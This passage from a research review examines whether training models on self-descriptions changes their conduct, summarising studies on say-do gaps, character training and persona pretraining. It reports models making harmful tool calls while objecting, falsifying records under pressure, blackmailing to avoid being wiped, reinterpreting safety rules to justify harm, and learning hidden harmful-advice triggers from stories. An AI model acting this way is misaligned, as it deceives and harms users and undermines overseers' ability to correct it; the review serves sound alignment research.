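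The study used a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and a larger model with more training might use its self-description more consistently. A habit that depends on the assistant format could still affect everything the model does as an assistant, because its tasks arrive in that format too. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can teach narrow self-statements, but they don't rule out teaching broader ones. A denial of consciousness also doesn't imply any particular way of acting, so there was little behavior to compare the denial with.

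### Objecting and doing it anyway

*Lumen-bench* gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and ordinary office tools that could carry them out. In one case, Qwen3-14B objected that a bribe was illegal but still tried to pay it.

A language model judge reviewed the 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive tool call. It classified 86% as simply carrying out the harmful request and 8.6% as combining a refusal or objection with a harmful call. When the researchers applied the stored calls to a simulated company, 69% of those in the second group changed the company's records or settings.

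The exact rate is uncertain. A human check of 83 cases found that the judge was right about two-thirds of the time when it reported a say-do gap. Adjusting for its errors gives an estimate of about 13%, with a plausible range of 5% to 24%. Across all 194,400 trials, the gap appeared in well under 1%, because most trials involved no substantive call. In nearly all of the harmful cases, the model raised no objection, which is a failure of conduct but not a say-do gap.

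About half of Llama 4 Scout's substantive calls combined an objection with harm, compared with 1% of GPT-4.1's and none of several other models'. If a model can object to a request while carrying it out, its self-descriptions could presumably also contradict its behavior, although an objection is not a self-description.

### Judging one way and choosing another

In *Lumen-bench*, the model's words and actions come from the same reply. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) elicited them in separate conversations and judged the model's actions against its own opinion. In one conversation, the model was asked which option a person in a story ought to choose, and in the other, it was put in that person's place.

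In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. An average below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

OLMo 3 chose the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed Reblitz-Richardson's screening. It did so less often in a second version of each scenario, which removed the bonus or other pressure. The second version is a needed comparison because the model reasoned before giving its judgment but had to choose its action with a single letter, and a hasty answer can differ from a considered one even when nothing is at stake. Letting the model reason about the stakes before it acted brought its choices closer to its judgments.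 These were still forced choices in hypothetical scenarios, and the model did not actually alter any hospital records.

Reasoning doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to its stated values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values they would encourage in people facing dilemmas, then had them write the advice. The match between stated values and advice scored 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30. Having the models reason before answering lowered the score in three of the four, for instance from 0.45 to 0.42 in GPT-4o. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because the scoring treats a value as neutral if the advice doesn't mention it, and good advice need not mention every value behind it.

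### Training can also narrow the gap

Some models in these studies had no detectable gap between their self-descriptions and their conduct, which suggests that developers may be able to prevent one. Reblitz-Richardson tested two assistants built from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights. The one Meta trained acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Tulu 3, trained by the research institute Ai2, showed no such gap. Pretraining can't explain the difference, but the two training recipes differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

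Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested this more directly by fine-tuning a model and measuring the gap before and after. They used data from an experiment in which 929 people played attackers choosing between two targets. Each person estimated how likely it was that new security measures protected either target or both, and then decided which one to attack, if any. Wang and colleagues counted a gap whenever someone attacked the target they had rated most likely to have protection.

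Without extra training, GPT-4.1 did this almost every time it simulated the same people. After fine-tuning on responses from about 30 people in only one of the experiment's eight groups, it did so much less often, and the improvement held when it simulated participants from all eight.

A gap of nearly 100% means that the untrained model's beliefs predicted its attacks almost perfectly, but in the opposite of the sensible direction. The model may have misunderstood the game, and a few dozen examples may have been enough to correct that. Correcting a misunderstanding would be easier than getting a model to keep to a stated value when doing so has a downside. The fine-tuned versions also failed to reproduce the statistical relationships in the human data, so they did not reliably imitate the participants.

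The beliefs were also about targets, not about the model itself. But each response in the training data paired a stated belief with the decision the same person then made, and that feature would be easy to copy. Correspondence training is similar in that it rewards children when their words and actions match. A dataset that contains only statements like "I always admit when I am unsure" doesn't pair them with decisions.

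## The view that self-descriptions shape what a model learns from examples

Developers usually train a model on both descriptions of its character and examples of good conduct. On the third view, the descriptions affect what the model learns from the examples. Examples alone leave the motive open. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question about a treaty could do so out of honesty or timidity, or because it has learned to keep its answers about treaties short. If other training text describes the model as honest, it will most likely learn honesty from the example, and that should affect its conduct in situations that neither the description nor the example covered.

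On this view, self-descriptions change a model's behavior mainly by shaping what it learns from examples, so the two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If descriptions changed behavior directly, they would work without examples. The dispatch task partly fits this view, since the documents strongly affected which crew the model chose until a few examples contradicted them.

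### One set of cheese preferences, two motives

Li and colleagues tested the idea with chat transcripts in which a model states its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The favored cheeses are cheap and easy to find, so a person with these preferences might care about price. They might instead be fond of American things or just like those cheeses, and the transcripts fit all three explanations.

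Li and colleagues then wrote two specs, documents that set out a model's intended character. One attributed the cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other to an attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about the affordability spec and another copy on synthetic documents about the other. Afterward they trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

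The two models came to differ on subjects unrelated to cheese. The one with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transportation and fashion. The one with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and some general instruction tuning, but no cheese transcripts, showed these values less strongly, so training on statements about cream cheese had strengthened them.

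A rough calculation shows why it might take both stages. Suppose there are three things the model could learn: that it values affordability (A), that it values American things (B), or that it has certain tastes in cheese and no general value behind them (C). Say that after the affordability documents these have probabilities of 9%, 1% and 90%. Say also that A and B each give any one of the cheese preferences a probability of 0.9, while C gives it 0.5. After ten preferences, the probabilities are in the ratio

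A : B : C = 0.09 × 0.9¹⁰ : 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ : 0.90 × 0.5¹⁰

or about 88%, 10% and 2%. The cheese preferences have made it nearly certain that the model has some general value. They have done nothing to the odds between affordability and America, which are still 9 to 1, where the documents left them.

One contrary example could undo that. If the model also prefers an expensive American cheese to a cheap French one, and this preference has a probability of 0.9 under B but only 0.1 under A, the odds between them drop to even. Something like this calculation would explain why documents about dispatch clerks had such a large effect when the examples were ambiguous and so little after a few unambiguous ones, although training doesn't explicitly carry it out.

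In the cheese experiment, the ambiguous examples were themselves self-descriptions, such as "I prefer cream cheese." Most of the documents described Llama in the third person, and these supplied the motive behind the preferences. A dataset of "I am" statements may therefore need an accompanying explanation as much as a dataset of demonstrations does.

The outcome was also stated preferences and opinions, which are close to self-report. The model gave up nothing by favoring a cheap painting.

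### From cheese to an email agent

Li and colleagues' other main experiment is a much harder test, using the simulated company whose email agent learns that it may be replaced. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist thought about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

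The demonstrations were simple conversations of one question and one answer, without tools. In the test, by contrast, the model had to read a long series of messages, notice the threat by itself and use tools. The average rates of harmful action were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning, no spec documents | 48% | 14% |
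| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither stage alone comes close to the two combined. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5, where demonstrations with reasoning produced only 20 points of the 63-point fall on their own. But in Qwen3 the demonstrations alone produced most of the fall, 40 of 47 points, though adding the documents still halved the remaining rate.

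The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 did about as well as it did without them on 40 times as many demonstrations. For Qwen3, the documents reduced the number needed by a factor of about 60 when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 when they did.

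With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions were close to zero, so the test could no longer detect a difference, and the comparison used only one training run. But the result is what one would expect if written reasoning also narrows down the motive. If so, a description would be an efficient way to give the model information that a developer could also provide through many well-explained examples.

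This is the best evidence for the third view at the top level of measurement, where a model acts with tools and has something to lose. It is weaker evidence about self-descriptions, because the spec contains arguments as well as traits. A model trained on an explanation of why ends don't justify means might apply that argument without having any particular view of who it is.

### The same refusal with better reasons

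In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a similar problem in Anthropic's own models. In one of their fictional tests, Claude reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

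They then generated new responses with an extra system prompt that described the assistant as, for instance, deeply opposed to deception. They deleted this prompt before training the model on the responses. The assistant resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on the best version of this dataset reduced misconduct to about 3%.

Since the assistant behaved well in both datasets, its actions alone can't explain the difference. In one published sample from the better dataset, the assistant describes itself while deciding whether to falsify performance data, writing "I am explicitly opposed to deception." In a sample from the plain dataset, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system but spends more of its answer on its assigned goals. The comparison can't separate the effect of the self-descriptions from that of the moral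 reasoning around them.

Another dataset worked even better, although the dilemmas in it are the users' and not the assistant's. Users ask for advice, such as whether to get around a safety rule at work for a good reason, and Claude gives a considered answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. Reaching that rate with transcripts that resembled the test took about 28 times as much data. The key step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

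This makes it harder to attribute the change in behavior to self-descriptions. The advice is about what the user should do, yet it changed what Claude did when its own continuation was at stake. A model can apparently learn a motive from well-explained examples, even when they contain little about the model.

### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other ordinary text. These documents, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of this material targeted blackmail or the other tests. After the documents, the researchers trained the models on a general set of conversations.

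Adding about 12,000 fictional stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many were about undramatic situations, such as a difficult conversation with a user, and their narrators described how the AI character handled criticism or kept calm. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction because a narrator can explain the reasons behind an action. They are unsure whether the emphasis on psychological health was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

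At a rate of 19%, the model still attempted blackmail nearly one time in five. Larger collections of documents worked better, up to the largest tested, about 350 million tokens, so even larger ones may reduce the rate further.

The documents also had to affect what the model does as "I", and they did so only partly. After training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Descriptions of Claude evidently help less when the model is answering as someone else. First-person training text might help because it is written in the model's own voice.

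### The version that answered questions about its values

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained each with reinforcement learning to test whether the effect of the documents would last.

| Version | Constitution documents | Conversations before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | General tasks such as math and coding |
| Documents only | Yes | The same general tasks |
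| Harmlessness | Yes | High-quality examples of avoiding harm |
| Values | Yes | Answers to users' questions about the model's own values and beliefs |

The values version is the closest thing to a test of self-descriptions in a developer's actual training process. In every conversation in this set, a user asks what the model believes or cares about, and the model answers in line with the constitution. The set therefore had no examples of the model resisting temptation or refusing a harmful request.

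Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents and the high-quality conversations lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents also combined well with reinforcement learning, producing a better final model. These findings cover the blackmail tests and a broader automated assessment as well as questions about the constitution, so they concern the model's conduct and not only its self-reports.

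Comparing the values version with the documents-only version would show how much the self-descriptions contributed, because the two had the same documents and differed in the conversations. But Kutasov and colleagues state their conclusion for the high-quality conversations in general, which include both answers about values and examples of avoiding harm. They also had no version that answered questions about its values without first training on the documents, so even a large advantage for the values version would not show whether self-descriptions can change conduct when no other text explains the character behind them.

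The reinforcement learning was also an easy test of durability because its rewards, unlike the profit examples in the dispatch task, favored the same behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks about avoiding harm, which they chose as the ones most likely to reduce misconduct. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

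### Adding self-descriptions after the examples

In the experiments so far, descriptions came before examples. Maiya and colleagues used the opposite order for their 11 personas, so their results can show what self-descriptions add to a model that already behaves in character.

Their method has three stages. First, they wrote the assertions, such as the humorous persona's claim to be comfortable joking about its own imperfections. In the second stage, distillation, they trained the student to raise the probability of the teacher model's in-character answers relative to the student's ordinary answers to the same prompts. In the third, introspection, the student answered ten prompts about its character 1,000 times each and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Asked for a biography, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".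 The student then trained on these answers and conversations.

To test what introspection added, Maiya and colleagues had the original model, without any persona, write the first answer in a conversation. Then a trained version took over and received the request "Tell me more." An ordinary first answer invites an ordinary second one, so the question is whether the persona returns. A separate program tried to identify the persona from the second answer. Its F1 score combines precision P, the share of answers it assigned to a persona that really came from it, with recall R, the share of that persona's answers it found:

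F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. The last row of the table gives the share of comparisons in which a language model judged the fully trained version more coherent than the one trained only with distillation.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after introspection as well | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than distillation only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

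Models trained with the full method also kept their personas better, on average, when users told them to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. Distillation had taught the models how a persona talks. After introspection, they were more likely to keep talking that way when the conversation gave them a reason to stop, roughly as the third view predicts.

A simpler explanation is that the models received more training. Introspection added 12,000 texts in the persona's voice, and Maiya and colleagues did not compare them with 12,000 ordinary conversations in the same voice. Many of the texts may not describe the model. In one, two copies of the sarcastic persona discuss watching paint dry in detail. The ten-turn conversations may also have trained the models to stay in character over several turns, which is close to what the "Tell me more" test measures. Maiya and colleagues suggest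 varying the amount, diversity and source of the introspective texts to find out how they work.

Most of these results concern style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. The clearest change in substance came from a malicious persona that offers subtly harmful advice. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67% to 54% in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. However, the persona's distillation data already contained subtly wrong answers, so demonstrations are enough to explain the fall.

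### First-person reflections from the start of pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added first-person text much earlier in training. They had another model write short reflections for about 10% of the documents in 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. These documents included all those that a classifier rated harmful and a random set of harmless ones with the same total length.

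Each reflection appears at a random point in a document, after a marker that identifies the speaker as the assistant. It comments in the first person on the text so far and may cite articles of a constitution that Minder and colleagues wrote. The reflections average 53 tokens, so they added only about 0.55% to the training text. They are closer to the first-person reactions in Wu and colleagues' study than to bare statements such as "I am honest", because they mostly apply values to subjects other than the assistant itself.

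Minder and colleagues pretrained several models with 3 billion parameters each. One was trained on first-person reflections throughout pretraining, one on the same reflections only near the end, and one on none. They then trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers also included first-person reflections.

The most informative test used two-option moral dilemmas on subjects the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The model trained with reflections from the start favored the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without any. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

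These are forced choices. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options instead of having it write an answer, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The gain was also smaller at a smaller scale, only about 2 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models would benefit more, but they have only two data points.

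### When the later conversations don't match

What makes this study important for the third view is how much the gain depended on the later conversations. Minder and colleagues repeated that stage with the same prompts but with ordinary answers instead of ones that expressed the persona. They then calculated:

extra gain = (improvement from matching conversations, with early reflections) − (improvement from matching conversations, without them)

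This would be about zero if the reflections and the conversations had separate effects, but on the dilemmas it was clearly positive. The values in the reflections affected the model's choices there only when the later conversations resembled them. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because the later stage has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining. Matching made much less difference on questions about the constitution and on resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer).

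They also checked whether the assistant could use something it had seen only in pretraining. They removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts where that article applied. The plain model never cited it, as expected, because it had no way of knowing the article existed. The model with early reflections cited it at 21% of the usual rate, so some of what it had learned from the reflections carried over to its answers as an assistant.

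Minder and colleagues' results are weak evidence that descriptions must come early. Adding reflections only near the end of pretraining did not improve results on the dilemmas, and that model did about 19 points worse than the one that had them from the start. But late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues also changed models' behavior in unfamiliar situations with documents introduced after pretraining. Their models were more capable, and their documents explained values at length instead of applying them in two or three sentences. Either difference might explain why later training worked for them.

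The gains partly survived more training. Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Every model then did worse on the dilemmas and on questions about the constitution, but the models with early reflections stayed ahead. Protection against jailbreaks mostly disappeared. The success rate for one set of plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

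Chemistry lessons don't favor any side of a moral dilemma, so this experiment tests whether the model forgets its earlier training. It doesn't show what would happen if the new examples rewarded the opposite values, as the profit examples did in the dispatch task. Minder and colleagues list whether the effects of that training survive reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Why character training can stay narrow

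Lindsey (2026) gives less reason for optimism than these experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

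This is a general judgment in a statement of research priorities, and it can't settle which kind of training text fails or how often. It still deserves a good deal of weight, because a team that trains production models sees far more of their behavior than three fictional tests can show. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and Lindsey was writing seven months after that study came out.

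The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues measured how much better some methods generalize than others, and even their best methods could leave many contexts unaffected. They also report a clear case of narrow learning. After training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

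The cheese calculation suggests one way this could happen. In a dataset of conversations only, the motives "honest" and "honest in conversations" both fit every example, just as affordability and patriotism both fit the cheese preferences. A self-description such as "I am honest" favors the broader motive only if the model has learned to apply such statements outside conversations too.

Claude 4 may have had this problem. Nearly all of its training in avoiding harm consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap is largely why it misbehaved when it had tools. They later added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some training conversations. The tools didn't help with the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same. Misconduct on the fictional tests still fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rule "behave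 well when there are no tools" no longer fit all the examples.

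## Does "I am" data act differently from "you should" data?

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on sentences like "I am someone who checks facts" with a copy trained on sentences like "Check facts before answering", while keeping everything else the same and measuring both self-reports and behavior. In the partial comparisons that exist, researchers changed the voice, format or wording of the training text but usually changed something else too.

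*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) came closest to testing this. Zhang wrote roughly the same safety principles as plain rules, as the creed of an invented religion, and as personal commitments. A teacher model answered the same 130 user messages under each set of instructions, refusing 100 of them, and Zhang fine-tuned three small models on the answers. A fourth training set used the creed but replaced 20 ordinary answers with self-descriptions. In one, the assistant is asked "What are you, truly?" and replies that it is a "Borrowed Spark".

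The test, HarmBench, measures how many of 320 requests for harmful or copyrighted material a model refuses. Before fine-tuning, the three models refused 56% on average.

| Training set | From the teacher's instructions | Refusals afterward | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | "Do not cause harm to people or groups." | 59% | +3 |
| Creed | "you shall not bring harm upon humanity" | 63% | +7 |
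| Creed and self-descriptions | The same as for the creed | 60% | +4 |
| Personal commitments | "I will not produce responses that cause harm" | 75% | +19 |

Zhang calls the personal commitments the "non-identity" condition and concludes that the largest gains don't require identity language. They don't require a religious identity, but the name "non-identity" is misleading. The personal commitments repeat "I will not" in almost every line and refer to "my role" and "my purpose", while the creed addresses the model as "you". When grouped by pronoun, the same results appear to favor "I" by a large margin.

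This comparison doesn't test "I am" data against "you should" data, because the instructions told the teacher how to write, and its answers are in the first person whether it followed the creed or the commitments. The two sets of answers differ mainly in style. When a user with heart problems asks how many energy drinks to have a day, the creed answer talks about returning "flame to darkness", while the commitments answer explains the danger directly and recommends seeing a cardiologist. Direct refusals may be easier to learn from. The models may also have started to refuse harmless requests. Zhang argues against this because their scores on knowledge tests held steady, but a multiple-choice test gives a model little occasion to refuse.

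A cleaner comparison is between the creed with and without self-descriptions, since Zhang says both sets contain the same 100 refusals. Adding the self-descriptions lowered the refusal rate by 4 points in Llama and 3 in Gemma, and made no clear difference in Qwen. This is some evidence that a few self-descriptions add nothing when many examples already demonstrate the behavior. However, the self-descriptions were full of mystical language about light and silence, and a plain "I refuse requests that could hurt someone" might have worked better.

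### The same sentences from different speakers

Wu and colleagues presented the same training sentences in different ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the trained belief on parts of the questionnaire left out of training.

| Presentation of the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
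| Thoughts of another person, Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The thought record did worse than Sam's thoughts in all three models, although the record is in the first person and belongs to the model. If the word "I" were responsible for the effect, the record should have done better. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the model producing the reactions as its own replies, not to grammatical person. The record may also have done worse because a log looks less like the conversations in the questionnaire. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best of the four and its choices shifted least, so poor learning of the text doesn't explain the differences.

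Even the worksheet produced 51% to 61% of the effect that the model's own replies did. Changing the speaker and the format together therefore removed at most about half of the effect, so the pronoun can't account for much of it, unless the change of format happened to offset part of the pronoun's effect.

The researchers also asked the questionnaire's questions about Sam instead of the model. Models trained on their own replies shifted more on questions about themselves, and models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted more on questions about Sam. This shows that the training effects depended partly on whose reactions the models had learned. But the difference was small. Subtracting the shift in answers about Sam from the shift in answers about the model gives a figure that differed by 2 to 4 points between the two kinds of training, while the shifts themselves were 15 to 22 points. Answers about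 Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, moved almost as much as answers about the model or Sam. The models apparently learned mostly a way of reacting that they applied to anyone.

Šekrst similarly argues that OLMo 2 came to talk about itself as an AI during fine-tuning, and not before, because the fine-tuning data put the phrase "as an AI language model" in the assistant's replies. The number of repetitions can't easily explain the contrast. If the phrase was as common in OLMo 2's pretraining text as in Dolma, the model saw it about 1,100 times in pretraining and about 1,700 times in fine-tuning. After pretraining, 74% of the model's first-person references to being an AI came where a story called for one. But the fine-tuning examples were also concentrated in far less text and came last, and either difference could have made them more effective.

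Minder and colleagues tested grammatical person more directly by rewriting the reflections in their pretraining documents in the third person, though only for their smaller model. On multiple-choice questions about following the constitution, the model trained on the rewritten documents scored close to one trained without reflections, but it was slightly more resistant to jailbreaks.

This looks like the best evidence that the first person helps, but the rewritten reflections no longer matched the later training conversations, which were still in the first person. That mismatch may explain part of the result, although matching mattered less on these questions than on the moral dilemmas. The first person also wasn't enough by itself. Most of the gain on the constitution questions also disappeared when the researchers kept the first-person reflections but stopped training the model to predict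 the harmful documents around them.

### Traits from characters in stories

An assistant can also pick up traits from text that never mentions it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give each other advice. In 100 of these stories, someone insults the person giving advice, who stays friendly but from then on slips harmful suggestions into the advice. The researchers then had another model play the user in chats with the trained GPT-4.1 about subjects such as cooking and home repairs. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of the chats where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the chats where the user became rude.

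This is a change in conduct, because the model wrote the advice itself in ordinary conversations. The change came from third-person stories about humans, and only 1.7% of the stories showed the behavior. So training text can change what a model does without using "I" or making any claim about the model.

A second experiment in the same study used stories in which nobody states the trait. The characters give good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggests that they enjoy or dread the task. In one story, the helper's fingers pause mid-keystroke when a colleague brings up the subject. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on these stories and then asked it to choose between spreadsheet tasks and tasks that involved comforting someone. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories about people who liked them and 16% after stories about people who didn't, compared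 with 43% after neutral stories. The preference also extended to subjects the stories hadn't covered. The model trained on spreadsheet lovers preferred logic puzzles to comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the other model. These are forced choices, so they are weaker evidence than the harmful advice.

The researchers also tested which characters had the most influence. They mixed two kinds of stories. In one, helpful people start talking about bees when someone says "don't". In the other, dismissive people talk about crows instead. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed. The difference was smaller when both kinds of characters were polite,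 about 30% for those who gave help and 20% for those who asked for it.

Some of the resemblances that affected whose habits the assistant picked up were hard to predict. When the characters differed only in the university on their mugs and sweatshirts, the assistant picked up habits from people at places like Yale and MIT about 50% of the time, compared with about 22% for people at less famous universities.

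This suggests that "I am" data might work because the speaker resembles the assistant as closely as a character can. If so, a sentence about someone similar to the assistant might work nearly as well. This would also explain why Sam's thoughts changed the models in Wu and colleagues' study. Sam reacted as an ordinary person would, and the system prompt had told the model that it was one too.

In most of the experiments, though, the model learned to write the stories as replies to a user's request, so text about other people appeared where the assistant's own words normally go. When the researchers trained a base model on the stories without the requests, it still learned mostly from characters that resembled the persona it was later prompted to adopt. The reply format therefore isn't necessary for this effect, though it may help.

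### What Claude is and what Anthropic wants

Kutasov and colleagues varied how training text attributes a trait to the model. Some documents used the framing "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X", others "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X", and others "Claude has a preference to do X". They also turned each set of documents into chats by having Claude write, for every document, a user question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. In these chats, the assistant explained its own values.

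With all three wordings, documents were better than chats at teaching the model facts about the constitution and preventing it from inventing details. Documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions. This suggests that self-descriptions in the model's replies are not always the most effective format.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents in pretraining and learns how to use them from chats. A chat that contains unfamiliar facts could teach the model that the facts are true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic. "I am" data has the same problem. If the assistant says it is candid, the model could learn that the assistant is candid or that it boasts.

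The tests in this comparison measured knowledge and self-reports, not conduct. That may explain why the results seem to disagree with those of Wu and colleagues, whose models changed most when the text was in their own replies. Wu and colleagues were teaching habits rather than facts, and a model needs to know very little to copy a habit such as a reaction to a late bus.

The wordings "Empirically, Claude tends to be" and "Anthropic wants Claude to be" also match the two messages in the tidiness experiment better than "I am" and "you should" do, because an outside speaker makes both statements. Kutasov and colleagues draw a conclusion only about documents and chats, and don't say whether one wording worked better than another. It is still unknown whether models resemble the children in this respect, but they could easily test this with the datasets they already have.

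Voice did matter when someone questioned the model: its answers about "Claude" differed from its answers about "you". Adding conversations with high-quality answers that followed the constitution didn't close this gap. Any description in the third person could create the same problem.

Part of the gap may come from how the question is worded rather than from the training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models describe their own behavior and found that their descriptions mostly fit AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model. So if a model answers "What do you believe?" better than "What does Claude believe?", a developer can't assume that it has applied the description to itself.

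### Rules with and without reasons

"You should" data often consists of bare rules, while text about a model's character tends to explain why the model acts as it does. The explanation might matter more than the framing. Li and colleagues compared three specs that share the same five rules. One only states the rules, a second explains the values behind each one, and a third splits each one into more detailed rules, matching the length of the explanations. They trained each model on the same amount of text about its spec, then on demonstrations.

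In the test where an email agent learns of its replacement, both longer specs led to less harmful behavior than the bare rules did. The researchers also looked for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Its rates were:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
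| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specs are the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain why the explained values did better. A model that knows what a rule is for has less room to read an exception into it. But the more detailed rules also helped, so the result doesn't show that instructions fail. Comparing the three specs also doesn't isolate the effect of "I am" wording, because a developer can explain the reasons for a command as easily as the reasons for a trait.

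Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from giving reasons. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on three versions of a constitution. One gives no reasons for its rules. Another says the model must follow the rules because the constitution assigns them, which is a pure form of "you should." The third bases most of its rules on loyalty to America. For example, it says that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

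The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for answering harmful requests that looked like math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% halfway through it. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and by the end they and the original were about equally harmful. Which constitution they had made little difference.

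Giving reasons also didn't stop the models from arguing their way around the rules. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the models claimed in their written reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". For gpt-oss-20b after the same rewards, the figure was 34%. This behavior is close to what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, and the model whose constitution gave reasons did it about as often as the others.

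Before applying the opposing rewards, Khursheed and colleagues asked the models to explain their preferences. The model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the patriotic reasons cited what was good for America. So the framing changed the models' stated motives but had little effect on how often they later broke the rules.

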